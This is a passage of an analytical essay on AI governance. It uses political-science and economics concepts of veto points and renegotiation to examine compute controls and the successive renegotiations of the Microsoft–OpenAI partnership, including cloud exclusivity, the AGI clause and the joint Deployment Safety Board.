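# AI governance forecasts and the constraints that companies and governments renegotiate

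## Veto points and how forecasts use them

AI governance consists of the laws, contracts and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the writing in the field forecasts what a new rule would achieve, which companies will be able to train the next generation of models, or whether one country can keep another from catching up. Many of these forecasts depend on someone refusing something, such as a licensing office blocking a chip export, a cloud company turning away a customer, or an app store rejecting an app. They treat the refusal as fixed, though companies and governments bargain over such refusals all the time.

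*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to give several parties a veto over the largest training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. Engineers would alter AI chips so that they process a job only after every party has signed it cryptographically. The signers might be a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, and the run would not start if any of them withheld its signature. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a shorter version of the argument, compares this to a shared "start switch" and includes it among its more speculative ideas. The idea has a precedent in nuclear weapons, whose locks need more than one authorized person to open them.

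The prediction that this design will prevent reckless training runs, because at least one signer will refuse, is a conditional forecast, meaning that it holds only if certain assumptions do. Here those assumptions are usually unstated. The signers must keep refusing for years, under pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake and from governments afraid of falling behind. Nobody can have enough unaltered chips to do the run elsewhere. Whoever wrote the requirement must also leave it in force. Cryptography doesn't help secure any of these conditions. Sastry and colleagues worried more about the opposite failure, in which too many parties with a veto block good projects along with dangerous ones.

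### Where the idea comes from

A veto point is a step in a process where one party's refusal can stop or delay what another wants to do. The party that holds it is the gatekeeper. The term comes from political science, where it arose in a dispute about doctors.

Doctors cannot always block health policies they dislike, contrary to what many scholars held in the 1980s. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, showed this by comparing Switzerland, France and Sweden. Scarcity did not explain doctors' power either. Sweden had the fewest doctors of the three countries in 1958, with 89 per 100,000 people, against 107 in France and 141 in Switzerland. Yet Swedish doctors lost nearly everything they fought for, and in 1969 the government put all hospital doctors on salary. Swiss doctors were still holding off national health insurance in 1970.

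Immergut's explanation was that a group can veto a policy only where the political system gives it the opportunity. Swedish governments had secure majorities, so once the cabinet had decided, opponents had no later chance to block the decision. In Switzerland, any group that could collect enough signatures could force a referendum. France is the most useful of the three cases here because its veto point disappeared while it was still in use. Under the Fourth Republic, governments had shaky majorities, and doctors sat in parliament in several of the parties that any coalition needed. No party dared to file a bill against them. Then the 1958 constitution let the executive legislate by decree. Within two years, Charles de Gaulle's government had imposed fee controls and begun moving hospital doctors to full-time salaries. Majorities in both chambers backed rival bills, to no effect. The doctors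 also went on strike, but the strike collapsed within months because the decrees let individual doctors bypass their association and sign contracts with the insurance funds. The doctors were no less skilled or scarce than in 1957, but they had lost their veto because the government no longer needed parliament's approval.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, shifted the focus from where a policy change can be blocked to who can block it. He defines a veto player as an individual or group that must agree before the status quo can change, such as a president or a party in a governing coalition. Change gets harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as the groups among them become more united internally.

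Applying this to AI requires counting both the parties that can stop an activity, such as a training run or a sale of chips, and the parties that must agree before the rule about that activity can change. The two counts can be very different. Five people may each have to sign before a training run starts, but if one minister can repeal the order that requires their signatures, the rule has a single veto player and is weaker than it looks. The number of signers may be all that matters for a forecast about next month, but a forecast about 2030 probably depends on the minister's power to repeal the order.

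A formal veto can also have little effect. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021) traces health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary in the 2000s and argues that an opposition's ability to block a government through a veto point depends on how stable the ties are among parties and between parties and voters. So a forecaster needs to know about the gatekeeper's situation as well as its formal powers.

### Why compute became the gate

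AI development offers few obvious points at which to control access. Researchers publish algorithms, anyone can copy data, and a trained model is a file. Once a file is online, taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, is different because it takes the form of physical objects. T. Hwang pointed to its importance for governance in 2018, but Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, were the first to make the argument in full. They based it on four properties of compute.

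- **Compute is detectable.** Training a leading model takes thousands or tens of thousands of specialized chips in a large data center. The kind of site that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably had a power capacity above 100 megawatts, and by one estimate only about 140 data centers of that size existed in the world that year.
- **It is excludable.** Whoever possesses the chips decides who may use them, in the last resort by disconnecting them from the network.
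- **It is quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Nobody can do that with talent.
- **Its supply chain is concentrated.** In 2020 TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors (GPUs) that go into data centers.

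The authors rated compute high on all four, and gave neither data, algorithms nor talent a high mark on any.

This is a good argument for where to place a veto point. It is a weaker guide to whether the company holding the veto will use it, because that depends on the company's interests, and the four properties are mostly facts about hardware and markets. Sastry and colleagues suggested that a cloud company could demand audit results from an AI developer before granting it access to large amounts of compute. (Know-your-customer schemes, which would oblige cloud companies to identify such customers, rely on the same position in the supply chain.) But they added that a regulator should ideally make the decision and the cloud company should carry it out, since a company that earns money by granting access will grant too much of it. By March 2024, as Heim and colleagues reported, almost all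 the start-ups working on advanced AI had entered "compute partnerships" with big American cloud companies, so the cloud companies already had business ties to the developers they would have to refuse.

The paper acknowledges that the hardware facts can change too. Each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance, so a fixed compute threshold misses more and more capable systems. The very best models should still need the most compute, as long as adding compute keeps improving performance. Some dangerous systems may never need much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. Buyers who are refused chips also find other sources. In the short run they smuggle chips, buy ones just outside the controlled range, or rent computing power from a cloud provider. In the long run they have a reason to build their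 own supply chain, which would end the concentration of supply that made the refusal possible.

### Why a gatekeeper changes its mind

All of that can happen even when a gatekeeper is trying its best to enforce a constraint. Two older ideas from economics and business studies explain why a gatekeeper may choose to relax it.

In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Moore and Hart observed that nobody can write a contract covering every contingency, and asked how far the parties could fill the gaps by agreeing in advance on a procedure for revising the terms. They concluded, among other things, that such procedures face severe limits because the parties can always abandon the old contract and negotiate a new one.

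In a hypothetical case, a developer promises to buy all its compute from one cloud company for ten years. In the fourth year it needs far more than the company can build, which neither side foresaw. Holding the developer to its promise is worth $2 billion to the cloud company, and getting out is worth $5 billion to the developer. Any payment between those figures leaves both better off, so we should expect them to agree on one unless something prevents a deal. Writing "the parties may never waive this clause" into the contract would not have helped, because the same two parties could agree to remove it. The calculation includes only the two companies' interests, not those of an analyst who had counted on the promise to limit how fast the developer could grow.

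The other idea is the obsolescing bargain, which Raymond Vernon introduced in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a foreign company invests, it can still go elsewhere, so the host government offers generous terms. Once the company has dug a mine, it can't move it. Local people learn the business and local competitors appear. The government now needs the company less than the company needs the site, so it asks for higher taxes or takes the mine. In his last book, Vernon expressed the government's attitude at this stage as "What have you done for me lately?", a line quoted in *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000).

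Chilean copper is the textbook case of an obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) recounts it from a 1973 study by Theodore Moran. Two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, had sunk money into Chilean mines, and Chile nationalized both. Kennecott had spent the preceding years building alliances inside Chile and abroad, and it got nearly full compensation. Anaconda had built no alliances inside Chile and got nothing. The weakening of the bargain may have been predictable, but no one could have predicted how much each company would lose by looking only at the mines.

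By 2004 most scholars of international business thought the model was no longer useful, because in manufacturing, bargaining power had mostly not shifted from companies to governments. A company that keeps bringing in new technology keeps the government dependent on it. In Mexico, power even shifted the other way. The government was strongest when foreign car makers first wanted to enter, and lost power once they had become part of the local economy. Eden and colleagues proposed dropping the assumption that power shifts toward the government, but keeping the idea that the two sides bargain repeatedly and that the outcome depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints.

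AI forecasts should use that weaker version, which compares what each party could do without the other today with what it could do in three years. A cloud company has leverage over a developer until the developer has its own data centers. A government that licenses chip exports has leverage over foreign buyers while they lack a substitute. If the controlled chips improve sharply every year, that leverage may last longer than the copper example suggests.

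### Deals, ownership and location

Three routes turn up repeatedly when companies try to escape a constraint in AI or to profit from one.

An exclusivity deal is a contract that reserves a product, license or service for one partner. It gives that partner a new veto over sharing it with others. The partner can later sell this right back, all at once or in stages, so there is little reason to treat exclusivity as permanent.

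Vertical integration means that a company comes to own what it used to buy from a supplier, such as its data centers. Whoever possesses the chips can deny others the use of them. A developer that owns its chips therefore controls its own access, and a safeguard that relied on a cloud company's refusal no longer works unless the law applies to the developer directly.

Jurisdiction shopping is placing an activity where the rules, or their enforcement, are more favorable. For AI, the options depend on where the computing hardware is. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) counted the data-center regions that six hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centers, offered to customers in October 2023. Only 39 countries had such a region, and only 30 had one with GPUs. Nvidia's H100, then the strongest chip for training, was available only in eight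 regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands. These figures are a rough guide to where the chips were, because the paper counted regions rather than chips and left out privately owned clusters. A state can impose its rules far more easily on a data center inside its borders than on one abroad, so a company choosing a site is to some extent choosing its regulator. In 2023 companies had few sites to choose from for top-end work. They gain options as more countries build capacity, and governments that compete to attract an investment (Vernon's "locational tournaments") have a reason to be lenient with the investor.

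Companies can take any of these routes with or without the gatekeeper's agreement, and a forecaster should distinguish the two. In a renegotiation, the gatekeeper and the constrained party agree to change the terms of the constraint. In a bypass, the constrained party reaches the blocked result without the gatekeeper's agreement, by a route the constraint does not cover. De Gaulle's decrees bypassed the French parliament. Swiss officials renegotiated after voters rejected a health insurance law in 1949 that had passed one chamber unanimously and the other with three votes against. The officials went back to the interest groups, and by 1961 they had dropped both compulsory insurance and limits on doctors' fees to avoid another referendum.

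A gatekeeper that someone has bypassed usually wants to close the gap. For example, Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800 chips, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe as a way around US limits on exports to China, and in 2023 the US government extended the limits to cover them. After a renegotiation, the gatekeeper has received money or something else in return and has no gap to close, so the new terms should last until someone's interests change again. Bypass and renegotiation are harder to distinguish when a gatekeeper knows about a bypass and lets it continue, because over time that amounts to consent.

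Forecasters should ask who can lift a constraint and whether the people who rely on it have a say. Public rules often give those people one. Sastry and colleagues recommended that controls on compute come with public notice and comment, judicial review and published reports. They meant these mainly as protection against abuse of the controls, but the same procedures would let people who depend on a control object before an official weakens it. A contract between two companies has no such procedures. Suppose it forbids either company to release a model without the other's approval. Outsiders may come to think of the clause as a safeguard, and a forecaster may lower the odds of a rushed release because of it. But the companies owe the approval only to each other, so they can quickly agree to waive it. People outside the contract will ordinarily have no right to object and may not hear about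 the change until later.

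## Microsoft's exclusive rights over OpenAI

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was a private arrangement of this kind. From 2019 OpenAI had to run its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and it could not change its corporate structure without Microsoft's approval. The contract would also end Microsoft's rights to new OpenAI technology once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. A forecaster in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that no rival cloud would sell OpenAI's models, that OpenAI could grow no faster than Azure, and that Microsoft would never get the most powerful systems. By the end of April 2026 the two companies had negotiated away the basis for all three conclusions.

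Much of what the public knows about the early terms comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. Musk's side filed them to support its claim that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so they are a partial record, though selective filing is less likely to distort contract terms than emails. The main sources for the later terms are the companies' own announcements, which summarize the contracts.

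The table lists the main versions. "API" stands for application programming interface, through which outside developers send requests to a model and pay for the answers.

| Version | What Microsoft could block | What Microsoft paid or gave up | What Microsoft got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Hosting on other clouds; changes to OpenAI's structure | $1 billion | Exclusive hosting and a commercial license |
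| 2023 | The same | $10 billion | A larger investment; reportedly, an AGI test of about $100 billion in profits |
| January 2025 | New capacity elsewhere, if Microsoft supplied it instead; API sales by rival clouds | Outright exclusivity on new capacity | A large new Azure order |
| October 2025 | API sales by rival clouds | Its right of first refusal; its consent to OpenAI's restructuring | A 27% stake, $250 billion of Azure orders, and a license to 2032 that covers AGI |
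| April 2026 | Only earlier launches on other clouds | API exclusivity and the exclusive license | No more payments to OpenAI; a capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, whatever happens with AGI |

### How Microsoft became the gatekeeper

Before 2019, OpenAI switched cloud suppliers when another offered better terms. In 2016 it ran its research on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sold it $50 million of computing for $10 million. It then moved to Microsoft, which had offered to donate $50 million of computing over three years. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought the job would lose too much money, and OpenAI took it to Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

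The 2019 deal ended this shopping around. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option for a second billion, and got exclusive cloud rights and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology. (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the cloud exclusivity to 2023, but the court documents support the earlier year.) Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected Microsoft to make far more from OpenAI's spending on Azure than from any return on the investment. So exclusivity was a commercial asset from the start, and Microsoft could be expected to sell it if offered enough.

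Investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm had to approve "Major Decisions", such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure, by a majority weighted by how much each had invested. Microsoft had invested 85% of the total, so it could block any of these decisions alone. It was a veto player in Tsebelis's terms, even though it had no seat on OpenAI's board.

Microsoft also had informal power over OpenAI. In November 2023, the board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, without consulting Microsoft, which learned of the decision minutes before Altman did. Within about a day, Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and his staff, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Over the next few days, Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Scott whether particular people would be acceptable as new directors. They turned some down, one with a "strong strong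 no". They had this leverage because Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's employees, many of whom had said they would resign.

Microsoft first formally loosened its exclusivity on January 21, 2025. It announced that it would have a right of first refusal on new computing capacity instead of exclusivity, and that it had approved OpenAI's building additional capacity, mainly for research and training (Microsoft, 2025). On the same day, OpenAI, Oracle and others announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project, at the White House. GeekWire reported at the time that Microsoft's change cleared the way for the project. A right of first refusal is much weaker than a veto, because the holder can stop a deal only by taking it on itself. Microsoft would now have had to build the data centers to keep OpenAI away from Oracle, and it had already declined a much smaller job in 2017 because of the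 cost. Azure remained the only cloud where developers could get OpenAI's API, which mattered most for Azure's sales.

### Consent at a price

OpenAI's for-profit arm capped what investors could earn, and any surplus went to the nonprofit that controlled it. The cap was loose, and Hood remarked in 2019 that it was larger than 90% of public companies. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap and turn the arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. Investors would exchange their capped claims for ordinary shares. Such a change in ownership structure is a recapitalization, which was a Major Decision under the 2019 agreement.

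OpenAI also had a deadline, because a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the recapitalization closing by the end of 2025. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, up to $10 billion was at risk. Microsoft had no comparable deadline, so delay would have hurt OpenAI more.

Microsoft and OpenAI argued over what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. The lower valuation presumably suited Microsoft because a given claim on future profits would then convert into a larger share of the company. In September 2025 they agreed on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft. New money from the SoftBank round diluted the stake to about 27% by the time the deal closed on October 28, when the stake was worth about $135 billion.

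Under other terms published by OpenAI (2025), the company promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and expanded them to cover models built after AGI. It could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI could now develop some products jointly with other companies, release certain models for anyone to download, and sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud. Microsoft's license also excluded OpenAI's planned consumer hardware. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion, seven-year contract with AWS.

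Most of Microsoft's new $135 billion stake probably replaced the large claim it already had on OpenAI's profits. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nobody outside the negotiation can say how much of the rest Microsoft got because it could block the deal. The $250 billion for computing power is also hard to count purely as payment for Microsoft's consent, because OpenAI needed to buy computing power from someone and Microsoft has to build and run data centers to supply it. Microsoft's clearest gains from its veto are probably the terms on AGI, since OpenAI had little reason to offer those without getting something in return.

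OpenAI needed more than Microsoft's consent to recapitalize, because the attorney general of either Delaware or California could have gone to court to stop it. Both supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. They had already forced one change in May 2025, when, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have taken control of the business away from the nonprofit.

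On the day the deal closed, Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a minority of the shares but kept the power to appoint and remove the new corporation's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. OpenAI must also give advance notice of major changes to its governance.

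These commitments should be harder to renegotiate than anything in the Microsoft contract, because OpenAI made them to public officials and no investor can waive them in return for money. The officials could still relax them, and future attorneys general may care less about them than Jennings and Bonta did.

Bonta also secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI's executives, worried that opponents would stop the restructuring, had discussed leaving the state as a last resort. OpenAI denied planning to leave. After the deal, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. If the report was right, the discussions amounted to jurisdiction shopping as a bargaining position, which may have had some effect without an explicit threat. It is doubtful that a move would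 have helped OpenAI much, because the charity had built up its assets in California and Bonta would have had a strong argument that they remained under the state's supervision.

### The Amazon deal and the word "stateless"

After October 2025, Microsoft could no longer stop OpenAI from buying computing power elsewhere, but it kept the right to stop other cloud providers from selling OpenAI's API. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced a deal that came close to violating that right and, in Microsoft's view, did violate it.

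Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to its $38 billion AWS contract from November, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026) instead gives $100 billion as the new total. As part of the deal, OpenAI would use two gigawatts of capacity running on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The companies would also develop models for Amazon's applications.

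Amazon also got an exclusive right, as AWS became the only outside cloud that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and manage AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks). So OpenAI was escaping one exclusivity deal partly by granting another, and Google's cloud was no better placed to sell Frontier than before.

The trouble came from the last part of the deal, under which OpenAI and Amazon would build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" together and offer it on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models.

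"State" here means the data a system keeps between one request and the next, and a stateless API keeps none. Suppose a shop uses a model through such an API to handle refunds. The shop first asks the model to read a customer's complaint, then asks in a second request whether the order qualifies. The second request has to include the complaint and the model's first answer, because the server kept neither. The shop's engineers must write the software that stores the history, queries the order database, tracks who may approve a refund and restarts the job after a crash.

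A stateful service keeps track of an agent's work between steps. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) explained that agents would carry a "working context" from step to step, made up of their memory, the state of their tools and workflow, and their permissions. A shop could then have an agent handle a refund from start to finish.

Under the October 2025 terms, API products that OpenAI developed with another company would be exclusive to Azure, while non-API products could run on any cloud. A stateful environment does much more than answer single requests, so OpenAI and Amazon could treat it as a non-API product. Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* draws much the same distinction between traditional API calls, which Microsoft had the exclusive right to deliver, and the new service, which would deliver OpenAI's models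 together with context about who was asking and what they had asked before.

A weakness in the argument is that a language model keeps no memory of its own. At each step, the stateful service must still send the model a prompt containing the relevant history and get an answer back. These requests look a lot like stateless API calls. If they count as API calls, they must run on Azure even when the surrounding service runs at Amazon, but if they are only the internal workings of a different product, they can run anywhere. Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Network World that OpenAI was trying to exploit a loophole. He added that if Frontier was a layer that sent calls to models on Azure, Microsoft would be paid for that usage.

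OpenAI and Microsoft tried to settle the point on the day of the Amazon announcement with a joint statement that their terms had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They said that Azure remained the exclusive provider of "stateless" APIs, that any stateless calls from a collaboration with Amazon would run on Azure, and that their agreements had "always contemplated" such collaborations. In their October summary, the companies had written "API" without the word "stateless". The contract may have contained the word all along, but Microsoft had now endorsed the narrower description, which can't have helped its position afterwards.

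The companies' joint statement said that Frontier would continue to run on Azure, but it did not make clear whose servers would run the models for customers who bought it through Amazon. Axios first reported that Microsoft's servers would run them for all customers. It then corrected the story to say that Microsoft's servers would be used only for customers who bought Frontier from OpenAI, and Amazon's for those who bought it through Amazon. If reporters who covered the deal closely found it this hard to follow, a forecaster reading the joint statement had little chance of working out what Microsoft could still block.

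By mid-March, Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon, according to a Network World article citing earlier reports. Unnamed Microsoft executives reportedly thought the arrangement was unworkable and broke Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI in principle, if not explicitly. The three companies were meanwhile negotiating to resolve the dispute before Frontier's full launch. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that Microsoft never sued.

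On April 27, two months after the Amazon announcement, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published new terms. OpenAI could now offer all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's license became non-exclusive. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total.

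AWS began offering OpenAI's products the next day, initially to a limited group of customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* reports that the products included OpenAI's ordinary models and the jointly built agent service, now called Bedrock Managed Agents. Amazon had spent the spring defending a product designed around the difference between stateless and stateful services. That difference no longer mattered after the settlement, which let Amazon sell both.

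OpenAI first bypassed, or at least tried to bypass, Microsoft's exclusive right, and the two companies then renegotiated it. Microsoft could have gone to court to close the gap, much as the US government closed the gap in its chip rules in 2023, but it took a payment and gave up the right. Foley thought the new deal mostly made official what was already happening, since OpenAI had also agreed the previous summer to run its services on Google's cloud.

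### Whether Microsoft lost or sold

Microsoft's shares fell about 3% after the April announcement, while those of Amazon and Google's parent company rose slightly. The Next Web attributed this to Microsoft giving up an advantage that drew business customers to Azure. On this view, the constraint failed because OpenAI outgrew it. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and by then several cloud providers were competing to supply it.

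The opposing view is that Microsoft sold its veto for a good price rather than losing it. Microsoft still has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and remains a major shareholder, with 27% as of the October deal. OpenAI's products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft, in the announcement's wording, "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Fortune (2026), which concluded that OpenAI had gained flexibility and Microsoft certainty.

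Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI since then supports this reading. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) reported from a regulatory filing that Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. That was perhaps 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, by the article's rough estimate. *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) put the figure for a single quarter at $10 billion, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. These sums are revenue, not profit, and supplying OpenAI with computing power is expensive. But Microsoft's sales to OpenAI would not normally grow like this if it had simply lost control of its customer.

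The second view is closer to the truth, though it fits October 2025 better than April 2026. In October, OpenAI faced a deadline and could not get around Microsoft's veto, so OpenAI had to give up a lot for Microsoft's consent. By April, OpenAI and Amazon claimed they had already avoided the right Microsoft held. Enforcing it would have meant suing OpenAI, Microsoft's biggest cloud customer, which accounted for 45% of its $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion. Microsoft got less for the right this time, mainly relief from its own payments and a promise that OpenAI's payments would continue.

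Microsoft did get something, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit had some value. According to Bickley, Amazon's investment depended on the delivery of Frontier, so a long court case could have held up money that OpenAI needed. After the dispute was settled, Amazon invested the full $50 billion for a stake of roughly 5%, as Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* reported in August, citing the *Financial Times*.

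Microsoft also needed the exclusivity less than before. It had invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and had begun releasing its own models. A party that can block a deal will accept less in return for giving up its veto if it has other ways to get what it wants. Analyzing an obsolescing bargain involves the same comparison of alternatives, and here both sides' alternatives were improving. That made a deal likely, though its date was hard to predict.

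For anyone hoping to use cloud companies to oversee AI developers, it matters little whether Microsoft sold its exclusive rights or lost them, because OpenAI no longer depends on one company that could refuse to host it.

### The AGI clause

People outside the two companies cared most about the clause on AGI. When OpenAI announced the 2019 deal, it wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. This implied that AGI itself would stay with OpenAI, under a nonprofit board whose duty was to humanity. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, sending its investors a check for their capped return, saying "bye" and getting on with helping humanity.

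The clause needed a definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over the years. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 36-page contract of 2019 used almost the same words, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, published after the contract became public at the Musk trial.

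This definition leaves a lot of discretion to whoever applies it, because people can disagree about which work is economically valuable, how much of it is "most", and whether a system that does a job well under supervision is highly autonomous. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board alone would decide whether a system met the definition. Fortune (2025) describes this as a possible source of leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI early.

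The companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete test for AGI in 2023. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. *The Information* described the test in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Public accounts do not explain how this test fit with the board's sole authority to declare AGI.

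The test makes little sense as a measure of intelligence, because a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, and a lab could build a system that met the Charter's definition years before it earned that much. But it is a sensible commercial term. Microsoft had risked $13 billion, and the test let it keep its rights at least until OpenAI could pay it everything it was due.

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI no longer had the final decision on whether it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, the companies' revenue sharing, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods (which would end in 2030 in any case). Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, likewise expected the panel's finding to trigger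 major shifts in how the companies shared technology and revenue. But Microsoft would keep its license to the models through 2032, including any developed after AGI, so the part of the clause that Levine and others had found most interesting was already gone.

In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The April announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, and Willison and Foley both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The panel may in theory still have a role in ending Microsoft's access to research methods, since the companies did not address that point, but its bigger role was in ending Microsoft's exclusivity and the open-ended revenue share, and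 both are already gone. There is no public sign that the panel, by then six months old, ever had a declaration to verify.

The best argument that the clause had been a safeguard is that it could have kept control of AGI with a board that had a charitable mission, rather than with Microsoft, which answers to its shareholders. If OpenAI built something that could transform the economy, the board could have kept it out of Microsoft's products and stopped sending Microsoft the profits. That would have protected against one outcome, in which a contract signed in 2019 forced the nonprofit to hand over its most important creation.

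The clause was a narrow protection, though, because it limited only what Microsoft could receive. It did not require OpenAI to test an AGI system, delay it or keep it off the market, so OpenAI could have declared AGI, cut off Microsoft and sold the system to everyone else soon afterward. The companies left safety review before a release to a separate joint body, the Deployment Safety Board.

The board was also badly placed to use the clause. Until 2025 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for its computing power, so declaring AGI would have taken valuable rights away from the company that ran its servers. After November 2023, the decision would have fallen to directors whom Altman had discussed with Microsoft's executives in advance. And if the reported profit test applied, the board could not have validly declared AGI until OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion, however capable those systems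 were.

The clause mainly gave OpenAI a threat to use in bargaining with Microsoft. OpenAI traded that threat away in October 2025, when it needed Microsoft's consent to the recapitalization. Outsiders who had counted on the clause to keep AGI in the hands of a nonprofit had no part in that trade. But Bonta and Jennings could hold up the wider deal, and they used that power to protect the foundation's control over directors and its ability to halt a release.

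## Safety approval before release: a joint board and a pause commitment

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, had to approve powerful OpenAI models before their public release. This rule looked like a stronger limit on releases than the AGI clause, and a forecaster in 2023 could have assumed it would hold, but Microsoft skipped the board's approval at least once while the rule was in force. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, seemed to offer a similar assurance when it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It openly rewrote that promise in February 2026.

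### What the board had to approve

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a submission to the British government days before the November 2023 AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, when no law or outside commitment required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment would include building the model into another product, such as Microsoft's Bing search engine.

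For each review, staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. They drew on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and sometimes on third-party evaluations. The review also covered "capability discovery", or trying to find out what a new model can do. By October 2023 the companies had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

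Microsoft then ran a second review on the finished product, which was sensible because a product can have content filters and limits on conversation length that the model alone lacks. But Microsoft ran this review independently, so OpenAI had a formal say only through the joint board.

When Microsoft described the board, it did not say what the thresholds were, who the members were, or what would happen if the two companies disagreed. In July 2024, OpenAI added only that the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", in a reply to a group of senators. The following week, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman to ask what that threshold was, how the board reached its decisions, who could veto a release, and when someone could overrule the veto. Without those answers, a forecaster could not tell whether the board could actually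 block a release.

### The India test

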